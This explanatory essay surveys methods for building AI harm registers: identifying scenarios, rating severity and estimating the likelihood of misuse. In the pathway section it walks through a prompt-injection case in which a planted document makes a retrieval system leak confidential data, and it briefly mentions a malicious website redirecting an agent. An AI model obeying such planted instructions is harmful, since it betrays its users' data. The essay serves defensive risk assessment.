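The "reverse" row is probably the hardest to find by other means, because a team that asks who would want to locate a picture will not think of someone who wants to keep it from being found. Only this row suggests the control of flagging accounts that keep uploading slightly different crops of one image. The team can skip combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse image quality".

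SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, is looser and quicker than HAZOP. A facilitator takes the whole system, or a large part of it, and asks "what if" and "how could" questions, such as "What if someone steals a newsroom's password?" or "How could a user get exact results for a residential street?" A team can finish in an afternoon, whereas a HAZOP may take days, but SWIFT will miss more detail. A small company could reasonably run SWIFT on the whole product and save HAZOP for the two or three most worrying capabilities.

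Neither method has much of a track record in AI. Khlaaf found little work that adapts general system-safety techniques to AI, and cites a 2015 version of HAZOP for testing computer vision as one of the few exceptions.

### The pathway method

A general-purpose model has too many uses for a team to examine each one like this. Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents with probabilistic risk assessment, but the classical version assumes that they can specify most failure modes in advance, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it for AI by going through the system's features instead of a list of familiar threats. They sort these features, or "aspects", into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the inputs, permissions and surroundings that let the system act) and impact domains, such as people's health or the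 power grid.

The assessor takes one aspect at a time, supposes it reaches the highest level plausible for this system, holds the others fixed and asks what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessor also considers what the system might do badly and what it might do too well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from "succeeding at something we don't want", which ordinary accuracy tests do not measure.

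Next, the assessor looks at pairs of aspects, because knowledge of security flaws, for example, is more dangerous in a system that also has network access. A team could check all 190 pairs that twenty aspects make, but the same aspects make 1,140 groups of three. For these larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues advise drawing on known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

The assessor then writes each finding as a pathway with six elements. One of their examples concerns an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents:

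1. Source aspect: the system can add outside documents to its store.
2. Hazard at the source: an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions.
3. Intermediate step: the system processes the document and files it.
4. Propagation: a routine question later brings up the document, and the system follows the instructions.
5. Hazard at the end: the system sends confidential data to an outsider.
6. Terminal aspect: the privacy and security of individuals.

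The pathway covers how harm spreads better than a NIST threat profile does, which makes it useful for describing societal harms. But it has no element for the actor, so a developer who uses it to describe deliberate misuse should add one.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors can rarely have both breadth and depth, and they choose breadth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems right for a first pass, but if the first pass turns up a scenario in which people could die, the developer should study that scenario in depth.

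### A rule for admitting entries

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose a test for each entry in a register of AI agents, systems that act on their own, for example by running code or browsing the web. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework requires each entry to originate in an element of the system, involve a failure mode and result in at least one hazard. The elements are components such as memory, design features such as access controls, and capabilities such as web search. The three failure modes are that the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For example, an entry for a malicious website whose text gives the agent new instructions passes the test. The element is web search, the failure mode is manipulation, and the hazards range from stolen data to harm to the user.

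The framework names 20 elements, 3 failure modes and 9 types of hazard, which allow 540 combinations. Khoo and colleagues warn that some combinations make no sense, and their worked examples include far fewer. An imaginary research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are likely and serious enough to require controls. A coding agent with more capabilities has 48, of which 25 require controls, partly because its imaginary owner is more cautious.

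The rule has a gap for dual-use tools, because every failure mode involves something going wrong with the system. A burglar who uses the photo tool exactly as its instructions describe has not manipulated it, and it has not malfunctioned. The framework lists illegal activities as a hazard, but none of its failure modes covers a properly working tool being used for them. A developer could close the gap by adding a fourth mode, "works as designed, for a harmful purpose".

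Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps a register short, but for a new capability it could remove the scenarios that have no precedent. Keeping those scenarios and marking them as unprecedented would be safer.

### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses, and AIAAIC covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Both show how a kind of harm can happen but are poor evidence of its frequency.

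An event usually reaches a public database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells others, and a journalist finds it interesting. A faked video of a film star easily meets these conditions, but a woman whose former partner found her through a photo tool may never learn how he did it. Suppose that in one year a database records 40 of 50 faked celebrity videos and 5 of 500 stalking cases. It would then contain eight times as many celebrity videos as stalking cases, although stalking was ten times as common.

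Changes in incident counts over time are just as hard to interpret. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) includes 346 AIAAIC incidents from May 2023 to October 2024 and 1,688 from the next twenty months. AI use grew a great deal over that time, but more reporting or more thorough collection would also have raised the count.

Asking a language model for scenarios does not remove the bias. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) cautions that generated harms may reflect biases in the model's training data. Bank fraud teams and police officers see many cases that never reach the news, so a developer should ask them as well as refuge staff.

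### Taxonomies and the feeling of completeness

A taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories, and the MIT AI Risk Repository combines the risks from many published frameworks. For each category, a team can write either a scenario or a reason why none applies. Khlaaf objects that lists of harms do not show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how probable it is or how to look for it. Khlaaf instead starts from the conditions in which the system will operate. The assessor considers every category, even those that seem harmless: the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and the organisation's assets. In one sample entry, a skin cancer classifier was trained on too few pictures of darker skin and classifies a malignant tumour as benign.

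Any such grid can make an incomplete search look finished. A team that has written the invoice scenario under "fraud" will probably mark that category as done and never think of the dating site. The categories come from harms that someone has already thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the specific hazards in their taxonomy as illustrative, and say that nobody can list all the ways in which AI could cause harm.

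Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 30 scenarios and the other finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all scenarios, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40. The teams have 36 between them, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss scenarios that are hard to think of.

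CASMI, a centre for the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern University, criticises organisations that use "we can't anticipate everything" as an excuse not to look for harms at all.

### Do tools for foreseeing harms work?

Several programs help people think of harms. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) created AHA!, which makes a grid of affected people and possible errors and turns each cell into an unfinished story, such as "you may be harmed because...". Crowd workers or a language model then complete the stories. In a test on five imaginary systems, including ones for hiring, loans and diagnosis, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 completions. The researchers judged 7 per cent of them meaningless.

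Asking about false alarms instead of missed cases changed the kinds of harm that came up for most of the systems. Asking about repeated or severe errors made no significant difference, perhaps because the wording barely changed. The crowd and GPT-3 also produced different answers. For a system that monitors employees' emails, their combined answers covered about 19 types of harm per affected person, compared with about 14 in the answers each produced separately, although some of this gain may come from having twice as many answers. The main limitation for dual-use tools is that the grid starts from errors, so it does not cover harm from people misusing a tool that works well.

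Farsight is a tool for people writing prompts for a new AI application. It shows them reports of similar incidents and drafts possible uses, affected people and harms for them to edit. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight with 42 people, who produced 895 distinct harms. They found that participants were better at identifying harms unaided after using it. Rating the harms remained difficult. One harm listed for an email tool was that a rewrite "could leak data from other users' email", and three raters gave it three different likelihood scores on a four-point scale. The entry left out how the leak would happen, so the raters may have imagined different scenarios.

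In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose uses of a technology and sort them into the risk classes of the EU's AI Act. In nine studies of facial recognition, 25 practitioners found the uses realistic and 94.5 per cent of the classifications accurate. Many of the uses were new to them, which is useful in a brainstorming aid. But a legal risk class does not identify who gets hurt or how, so a developer would still have to write the harm scenarios.

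RiskLens, by Tang and colleagues, searches for past incidents that resemble a new product. For an email marketing tool, it found a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a plain text search returned one in which the voice assistant Alexa suggested a dangerous dare. GPT-4o chose the incidents from RiskLens in 86.2 per cent of comparisons. Some agreement was to be expected, because GPT-4o had supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens. In a sample of 50 comparisons, a human rater agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time.

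Twenty-one people, all with some experience of AI, then planned a risk assessment, used RiskLens and revised their plans. They rated the new plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. They also reported considering a broader range of risks (average rating 4.24), but were less sure that they had become better at setting priorities (3.52). One participant found a generated scenario "a little bit disconnected" from the incident it was based on. Participants were rating their own plans, and no comparison group revised its plans without RiskLens, so the second plans might have seemed better even without the tool.

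Paper forms may also help people to imagine harms, as the researchers concluded in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) after classroom teams each filled in one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot. There is fair evidence that prompts and examples lead people to consider more harms, but none of these results shows whether these are the harms that later occur. Current models should generate better text than GPT-3 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker.

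### How fine the rows should be

The rule for affected parties also applies to scenarios. A scenario should have its own row if the actor, the tool's contribution or the control that would interrupt it differs from those in the existing rows. Invoice fraud against a builder's customers and against a solicitor's clients can share a row, because the same gang could do both in the same way.

Splitting rows too finely can hide a large risk. Suppose the writing assistant would contribute to 60 invoice frauds a year, and the developer has promised to act on any row with more than 20. If the register has a separate row for each of twelve trades, with five cases in each, no row reaches the limit. A developer who wants that much detail should keep a parent row with the total.

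Detail can also distort judgement, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable but often more convincing. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, although this could not be more likely than the break alone. An assessor should therefore treat the builder and the £40,000 as one example, and rate the whole class of frauds it represents.

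### Describing dangerous scenarios

Some scenarios could help people cause the harm they describe, but a developer can usually write them in general terms. For example: "A person with some scientific training uses the model to get past a step he had failed at, and makes a biological agent that infects the public." This gives the actor, the model's contribution and the harm, which is enough to show who should assess the risk. It doesn't identify the agent, the step or the questions he would ask the model.

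The specialists who test the model need more than that. A workable rule is to include a detail only if removing it would change a rating, a test or a control. If the detail would also save an attacker time, it belongs in a restricted version. NIST accepts that developers may limit the sharing of sensitive documentation to national security authorities. It also warns that developers may lack the expertise to assess some of these risks. They may therefore not recognise which details are dangerous, so a specialist should read the draft before it circulates.

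A company could use secrecy to hide an embarrassing weakness, so the ordinary register should show where the developer has withheld details and name an outside reviewer who has read them. For many small tools, publishing the details does more good than harm. A stalker who has the photo tool gains little from a list of the features that reveal which street a photo was taken on, but a refuge could use the list to teach women which pictures not to post.

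## Severity: how bad the harm would be

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the scenario happened, however unlikely it is. The specimen row for the photo-location tool lists the severity of the stalking scenario as "very high: serious injury or death", which gives a broken jaw the same rating as a death. To rate severity, an assessor has to consider how deeply the harm affects each person, how many people it reaches, how far they can recover, how fast it happens and whether it sets off further harms.

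### Gravity, numbers and recovery

Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to the principles, defines scale as the gravity of the harm and scope as the number of people affected. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return the victims to a situation at least as good as their old one. Money counts as a remedy only if it achieves that. A bank that refunds the £40,000 a couple lost to invoice fraud restores nearly everything. Paying a woman shown in a fake nude picture does not restore her old situation, because other people still have copies.

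An impact can be severe on one of these tests alone. A single murder is severe because of its gravity, and a leak of a million home addresses may be severe because of its scope. The size of the company doesn't change how severe the impact is. The United Nations gives the example of a metal trading company with fewer than ten staff that buys from a conflict zone, and a two-person company with a photo-location tool could be in a similar position.

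Recovery also depends on how soon somebody acts. If a company unfairly dismisses workers and waits a year to offer them their jobs back, some will have moved away to find work. A fake picture may have to be removed within a few hours, before other people save it. Each register row should therefore state how quickly someone would have to respond for the response to help.

### Speed and further harms

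The EU's Code of Practice adds speed and knock-on effects. In Appendix 1.2.2, the European Commission lists six characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk:

- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause a disproportionate impact.

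Reach and irreversibility largely repeat the UN's tests of scope and remedy. The register should note speed separately because it limits what a developer can do after release. Grok's account had posted millions of images by the time X restricted the feature. Small tools can also set off chain reactions. A woman whose address leaks may have to move, and then lose a job she can no longer reach.

The first and last characteristics describe how a harm comes about more than how bad it is. The list also omits depth. If a chatbot taught a hundred million people the wrong date for a battle, the error would have great reach and speed and might be hard to undo, but few people would be much worse off. The list, which the Commission uses to identify systemic risks, would be a poor severity scale by itself.

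Estimates of how many people would be harmed can be too low when many organisations rely on one model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures and correlated bias among the factors that can make harm significant, severe or catastrophic. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients, but a model used by 300 hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them in the same week. An estimate based on a trial in one hospital would therefore be far too low.

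### A five-level scale

The hypothetical scale below rates only the depth of harm to one person. The number of people goes in a separate field.

| Level | Bodily | Financial | Dignity or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slight | A bruise | £20 spent on useless herbal pills | A stranger learns which town she lives in |
| 2. Moderate | A broken wrist that heals in two months | A month's wages | Her employer learns that she visited a fertility clinic |
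| 3. Serious | An injury that leaves a permanent limp | A couple's £40,000 savings | Colleagues pass round a fake nude picture of her |
| 4. Very serious | Paralysis | The family home | Anyone who searches for her name finds such pictures, and she gives up her career |
| 5. Extreme | Death | Home, income and savings, with debts she can never repay | She has to live in hiding under a new name for good |

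The levels do not line up across the three columns, because people would find it easy to choose between some harms in the same row. Nearly everyone would rather be destitute than dead, and many well-paid people would give up a month's wages to avoid a broken wrist. The financial column probably should not reach level 5. Severity in the dignity column varies most from person to person. In some families, a fake nude picture would put a woman's life in danger, and the scenario would then need a bodily rating as well.

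A developer can reduce the problem by always writing the kind of harm next to the number, as in "bodily 4", and by giving a reason whenever a decision depends on comparing two columns. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can seem more precise than they are, particularly when compared across domains. They add that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to capture even on rough qualitative scales.

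The mismatch gets worse when a scale combines depth and number. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the total harm to the world on five levels, with anchors for ten kinds of harm. "Substantial" harm, level 3, covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm, level 4, runs up to a million deaths or $10 billion. One casualty therefore corresponds to about $1 million at the top of level 3, and one death corresponds to $10,000 at the top of level 4. American regulators have typically valued preventing a death at around $10 million or more.

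The financial column also has a gap. Level 5, "catastrophic" harm, means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. Saeri and colleagues knowingly created this gap when they raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. They also acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

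### A million small losses or ten homes

Suppose the writing assistant could help one fraudster take $10 from each of a million people with a fake charity appeal, and help a second fraudster cheat ten people out of their homes, worth $300,000 each. The developer has time to prevent only one of these frauds.

The charity fraud takes more money, $10 million against $3 million. But $10 matters more to someone who has little left. Economists often allow for this by measuring welfare as the logarithm of wealth, which makes losing half of one's wealth equally bad for rich and poor. Suppose everyone starts with $310,000. Each homeowner's welfare falls by ln(310,000 ÷ 10,000), or 3.43, for a total of 34.3 across all ten. Each donor's welfare falls by ln(310,000 ÷ 309,990), or about 0.0000323, for a total of 32.3 across the million. By this measure, the loss of the homes is slightly worse, but the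 charity fraud would be worse if it took $11 from each donor.

The case for summing is that each of those small losses is real. If they counted for nothing, a fraudster could steal any amount without doing serious harm, as long as he spread the thefts thinly enough. The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper argument, based on what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Here, if the ten homeowners were among the million, each person would compare a certain loss of $10 with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a $300,000 home, which is an average loss of $3. Some people would pay $10 to avoid that risk and others would not, so a near tie is not absurd.

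Others would give priority to the worst off. In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This extra weight is in addition to the greater welfare a poor person gets from a dollar, which the logarithm already covers. If the developer gave the homeowners' welfare double weight, their total would rise to 68.7, and the charity fraudster would have to take just over $21 from each donor to match it. Enough small losses could still outweigh the loss of the homes. Absolute priority would prevent that, but it would also make one person's loss of $300,000 worse than a million people's losses of $290,000 each, which is very hard to accept.

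Assessors can also refuse to compare the totals. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon would free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the trapped man's and nobody suffers the sum of the viewers' annoyance. By the same reasoning, the $10 million lost in the charity fraud is a total that no single victim bears.

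According to the United Nations, human rights law does not rank rights, and a company cannot offset harm in one area with a benefit in another. But a company that cannot address every harm at once should still start with the most severe. A developer with one available engineer also has to choose which harm to address first, and if it declines to compare them, it will probably choose by cost or publicity.

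When losses are this unequal, it seems right to put the homeowners first, partly because a refund would fully make up the donors' losses. That reason is weaker if nobody will pay the refunds, and few people pursue a fraudster for $10. When harms are of similar depth, the number of victims seems clearly to matter, so stalking 300 people is worse than stalking 30. A register that keeps depth, number and recovery in separate fields lets readers apply any of these views. The developer should mark the rows whose order depends on which view is applied.

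### Where leading developers draw the line

Developers of the most capable models use severity to decide which risks get their strictest procedures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

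The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, used almost the same figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The company has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, so the 2023 wording shows only where the company started.

California's legal threshold is much lower. Under the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to show how it meets this law, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

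The two halves of OpenAI's definition fall on different levels of the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. Thousands of deaths would be "severe", while hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be "catastrophic". If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the ratio in OpenAI's definition is $100 million per death or grave injury. At the lower limits of the experts' catastrophic level, it is $100,000 per death. Two institutions can therefore use similar words and sums of money but differ a thousandfold in how they weigh deaths against dollars.

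OpenAI sensibly sets a high cut-off so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. But a developer who used the cut-off to decide what belongs in a harm register would leave out nearly every scenario described so far. Five hundred murders would not count. Nor would the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok made in nine days, because OpenAI's definition has no measure for dignity or privacy.

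Severity is also hard to rate when the harm is spread across many separate events. Suppose a medical chatbot's bad advice killed three people in each of 400 towns. The 1,200 deaths would far exceed California's figure of 50, but no single incident would come near it. OpenAI's definition sets no time period and does not specify whether to add such deaths together.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also filters capabilities by five criteria, all of which must be met. The danger a capability poses must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Invoice fraud could fail the novelty criterion however much money people lost. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed manipulation from the framework when it revised it in 2025, and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring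 use. The European Commission, by contrast, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory of the Code must consider, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It also includes non-consensual intimate images among the examples signatories should draw on when looking for further risks.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues made the largest recent attempt to rate the severity of AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

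For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm over the next five years, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no further measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

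| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10 per cent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Average severity dropped by about 0.4 of a level for a typical risk.

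A chance of 21 per cent covers every route to the catastrophic level, including a loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different routes. The 18 probabilities also cannot be added up, because one disaster could belong under several headings.

The top five averages differ by only 0.05 of a level, so their order means little. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from level 1 to level 2 is tiny compared with the step from 4 to 5. A risk with even chances of negligible and catastrophic harm would average 3, the same as one certain to cause substantial harm. The full distribution of points is more informative, and a developer can record one in a register too. For the stalking scenario, the developer might give 40 points to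 bodily level 2, 35 to level 3, 15 to level 4 and 10 to level 5. With five cases a year before controls, that implies about one death every two years, which a rating of "very high" does not show.

The probabilities may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters. Some had volunteered, perhaps because they were already worried. About 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but the true figure could still be 2 per cent where the experts put 20.

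The difference between the two scenarios does not measure how well any control works, because the experts were free to imagine their own mitigations and the ratings for the riskiest categories could fall the most. The categories are also too broad to use for rating a register row, because "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and one person misusing a program from the internet.

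One participant raised a problem that better anchors would not solve. Doctors use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The likely alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients might not get because their insurance would not cover it. The participant asked whether to count all the deaths under the formula or only those beyond what would happen without it, which the rating scale did not specify.

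## Likelihood of misuse, and compared with what

In the specimen row for the photo-location tool, the predicted number of stalking cases before controls is about five a year. A developer cannot test violent men to measure this rate, as an engineer can measure a pump's failure rate by running a thousand pumps and counting the failures. Violent men also change their behaviour when the tool changes.

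### Why misuse has no fixed rate

People who misuse a tool can adapt to its controls, whereas a pump wears out at the same speed whether or not anyone has predicted it. For example, a stalker who finds that the tool hides exact locations on residential streets can instead upload a picture taken at his former partner's gym.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), the risk analysts Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argue that the problem arises because attackers study their options before they act, so they may know things that the defender's experts do not. Suppose a thief wants a newsroom account for the photo tool, and one of two newsrooms still uses a leaked password. An assessor who doesn't know which one gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the target. That is the best estimate her information allows, but the thief has tried the password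 and is certain to choose the newsroom where it works. Acting on an estimate can also make it wrong. If the developer rates one newsroom as an unlikely target and checks only the other's logins, the thief has a good reason to prefer the unchecked one.

Cybercrime is similarly unstable, so any estimate of ransom attacks soon needs revision. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that ransom payments can vary greatly from year to year. The Clop gang, once known for both locking its victims' files and stealing copies, had increasingly turned to theft alone.

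A harm register can give a yearly estimate for common misuse by many unskilled people, much as insurers price burglary cover from past claims. Burglars adapt, but past claims are still useful because thousands of burglars make separate decisions and their habits change slowly. An estimate is much less reliable if the scenario depends on one well-informed gang or a state. The register's row for that scenario should concentrate on what the attackers could do and what would make them try.

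### What a likelihood rating must state

A likelihood rating needs a clear definition of the event, a period and a number of users, because a low rate per search can still produce several cases a year. Suppose one search in a million on the photo tool leads to a stalking case. If 50,000 users each make eight searches a month, they make 4.8 million searches a year, and the developer should expect about five cases.

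The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, one aircraft flying continuously would have such a failure about once in 114,000 years, while a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have one every ten years.

The form of release also affects the estimate of likelihood. The developer of a hosted service can count its users and close their accounts. If people can download the model, the developer may never learn how many use it, so the register should give a rate per 100,000 downloads and state the assumed number of downloads.

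Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent and "unlikely" as one below 33 per cent. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people read sentences from the panel's reports and gave the probabilities they thought the words expressed. Their answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers beside the word. A later study in 24 countries found much the same.

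Vague wording also makes a bad estimate harder to correct. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove. If a developer instead predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures barely change, the estimate clearly needs to be re-examined.

### Actors, attempts and success

A developer can break the likelihood of deliberate misuse into three factors:

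**Expected harmful events per year = actors with intent and access × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt**

The table shows how the specimen's five cases might arise. Apart from the test result, the values are guesses.

| Factor | Value for the photo tool | Evidence that could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors with intent and access | 20 of the 50,000 users | Police and refuge figures on stalking; abuse reports from similar tools |
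| Attempts per actor | 2 a year | Logs of similar tools; the time and money an attempt costs |
| Chance of success | 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.124 | The developer's own test for 0.31; refuge case files for 0.40 |

The product is 20 × 2 × 0.124, or 4.96 cases a year. The chance of success, 0.124, has two parts because the man has to complete a chain of tasks, as in a threat profile. First, the tool must work out where the picture was taken, which it did for 62 of 200 test pictures, or 31 per cent. The man must then find the right house within 200 metres and go there, which the developer guesses he would do 40 per cent of the time.

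A capability test measures only part of one factor in misuse risk. According to NIST, that risk also depends on the "motivations, resources, and constraints" of malicious actors and on society's defences, none of which a developer can measure by testing the model.

The test can mislead even about what it covers, because the developer tested one picture at a time and a stalker may have five pictures of the same woman's surroundings. If the tool's results on the five pictures were independent, its chance of placing at least one would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, and the expected number of cases would rise from 5 to 13.5. The real increase would probably be smaller, because if the tool fails on one picture of a featureless street, it is likely to fail on the others too.

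An average number of attempts per person can hide a few very active people. The abusive Grok users in Fontana and colleagues' count obtained fewer than two sexualised images each on average, but the nine most active obtained about 34 each.

The factors can also rise together. If an update doubles the tool's chance of success, and news of it increases the number of stalkers using the tool by 50%, the number of cases triples. Murray and Barrett's team acknowledge that their method does not measure this link between success and the number of actors.

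Multiplying three guesses also multiplies their errors. Suppose the developer knows each factor only to within a factor of three, so that the number of stalkers could be anything from 7 to 60. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.2 cases a year and multiplying the three highest gives 134, but the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, which gives a range of 0.7 to 33 cases. The specimen's range of 1 to 20 is narrower, which looks overconfident for a developer with no data on how often people would try.

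### A method for putting numbers on cyber misuse

The two papers just mentioned come largely from one team, based at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The methodology paper sets out a way to estimate the harm that people could do with AI, and the cybersecurity paper applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of actor, target and attack. In the methodology paper's example, the types allow 560 combinations. The nine that the team modelled range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
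2. Split each scenario into four factors, namely the three above and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each factor in a world where attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to represent how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into an expected yearly loss in dollars.

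An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, such as getting into a network, moving through it and locking or stealing data. If four stages each succeed 90 per cent of the time and a fifth succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. An AI system that made the four easy stages certain would raise this only to 20 per cent, while one that doubled the chance at the hard stage would raise it to 26 per cent. A developer can use this calculation to decide which of a system's abilities most needs testing.

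The team based the figures without AI on police and government data, news reports, security companies' statistics and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario. They also tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to check, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test was clever but involved only one person. The underlying data is poor because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks.

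To connect test scores to crime, the team then chose Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that reward people for reporting them. Neither measures how well an AI system can deceive a person, although several of the attacks begin with deception.

### Asking experts

No data links benchmark scores to the number of successful attacks, so the estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into numbers. An expert imagines an AI system for which a particular benchmark task is the hardest it can complete, then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to the system would get into a small company's network.

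For each answer, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. People who have to think about the extremes tend to be less overconfident. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons, then answer alone again. This procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and is a variant of the Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used for severity.

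Collecting expert estimates is slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so it could require 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The experts covered only that model. For the other eight models, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

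To combine the answers, a computer draws one value for each factor from a single expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's estimates together. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses, which shows how uncertain the experts are.

### What the nine models showed

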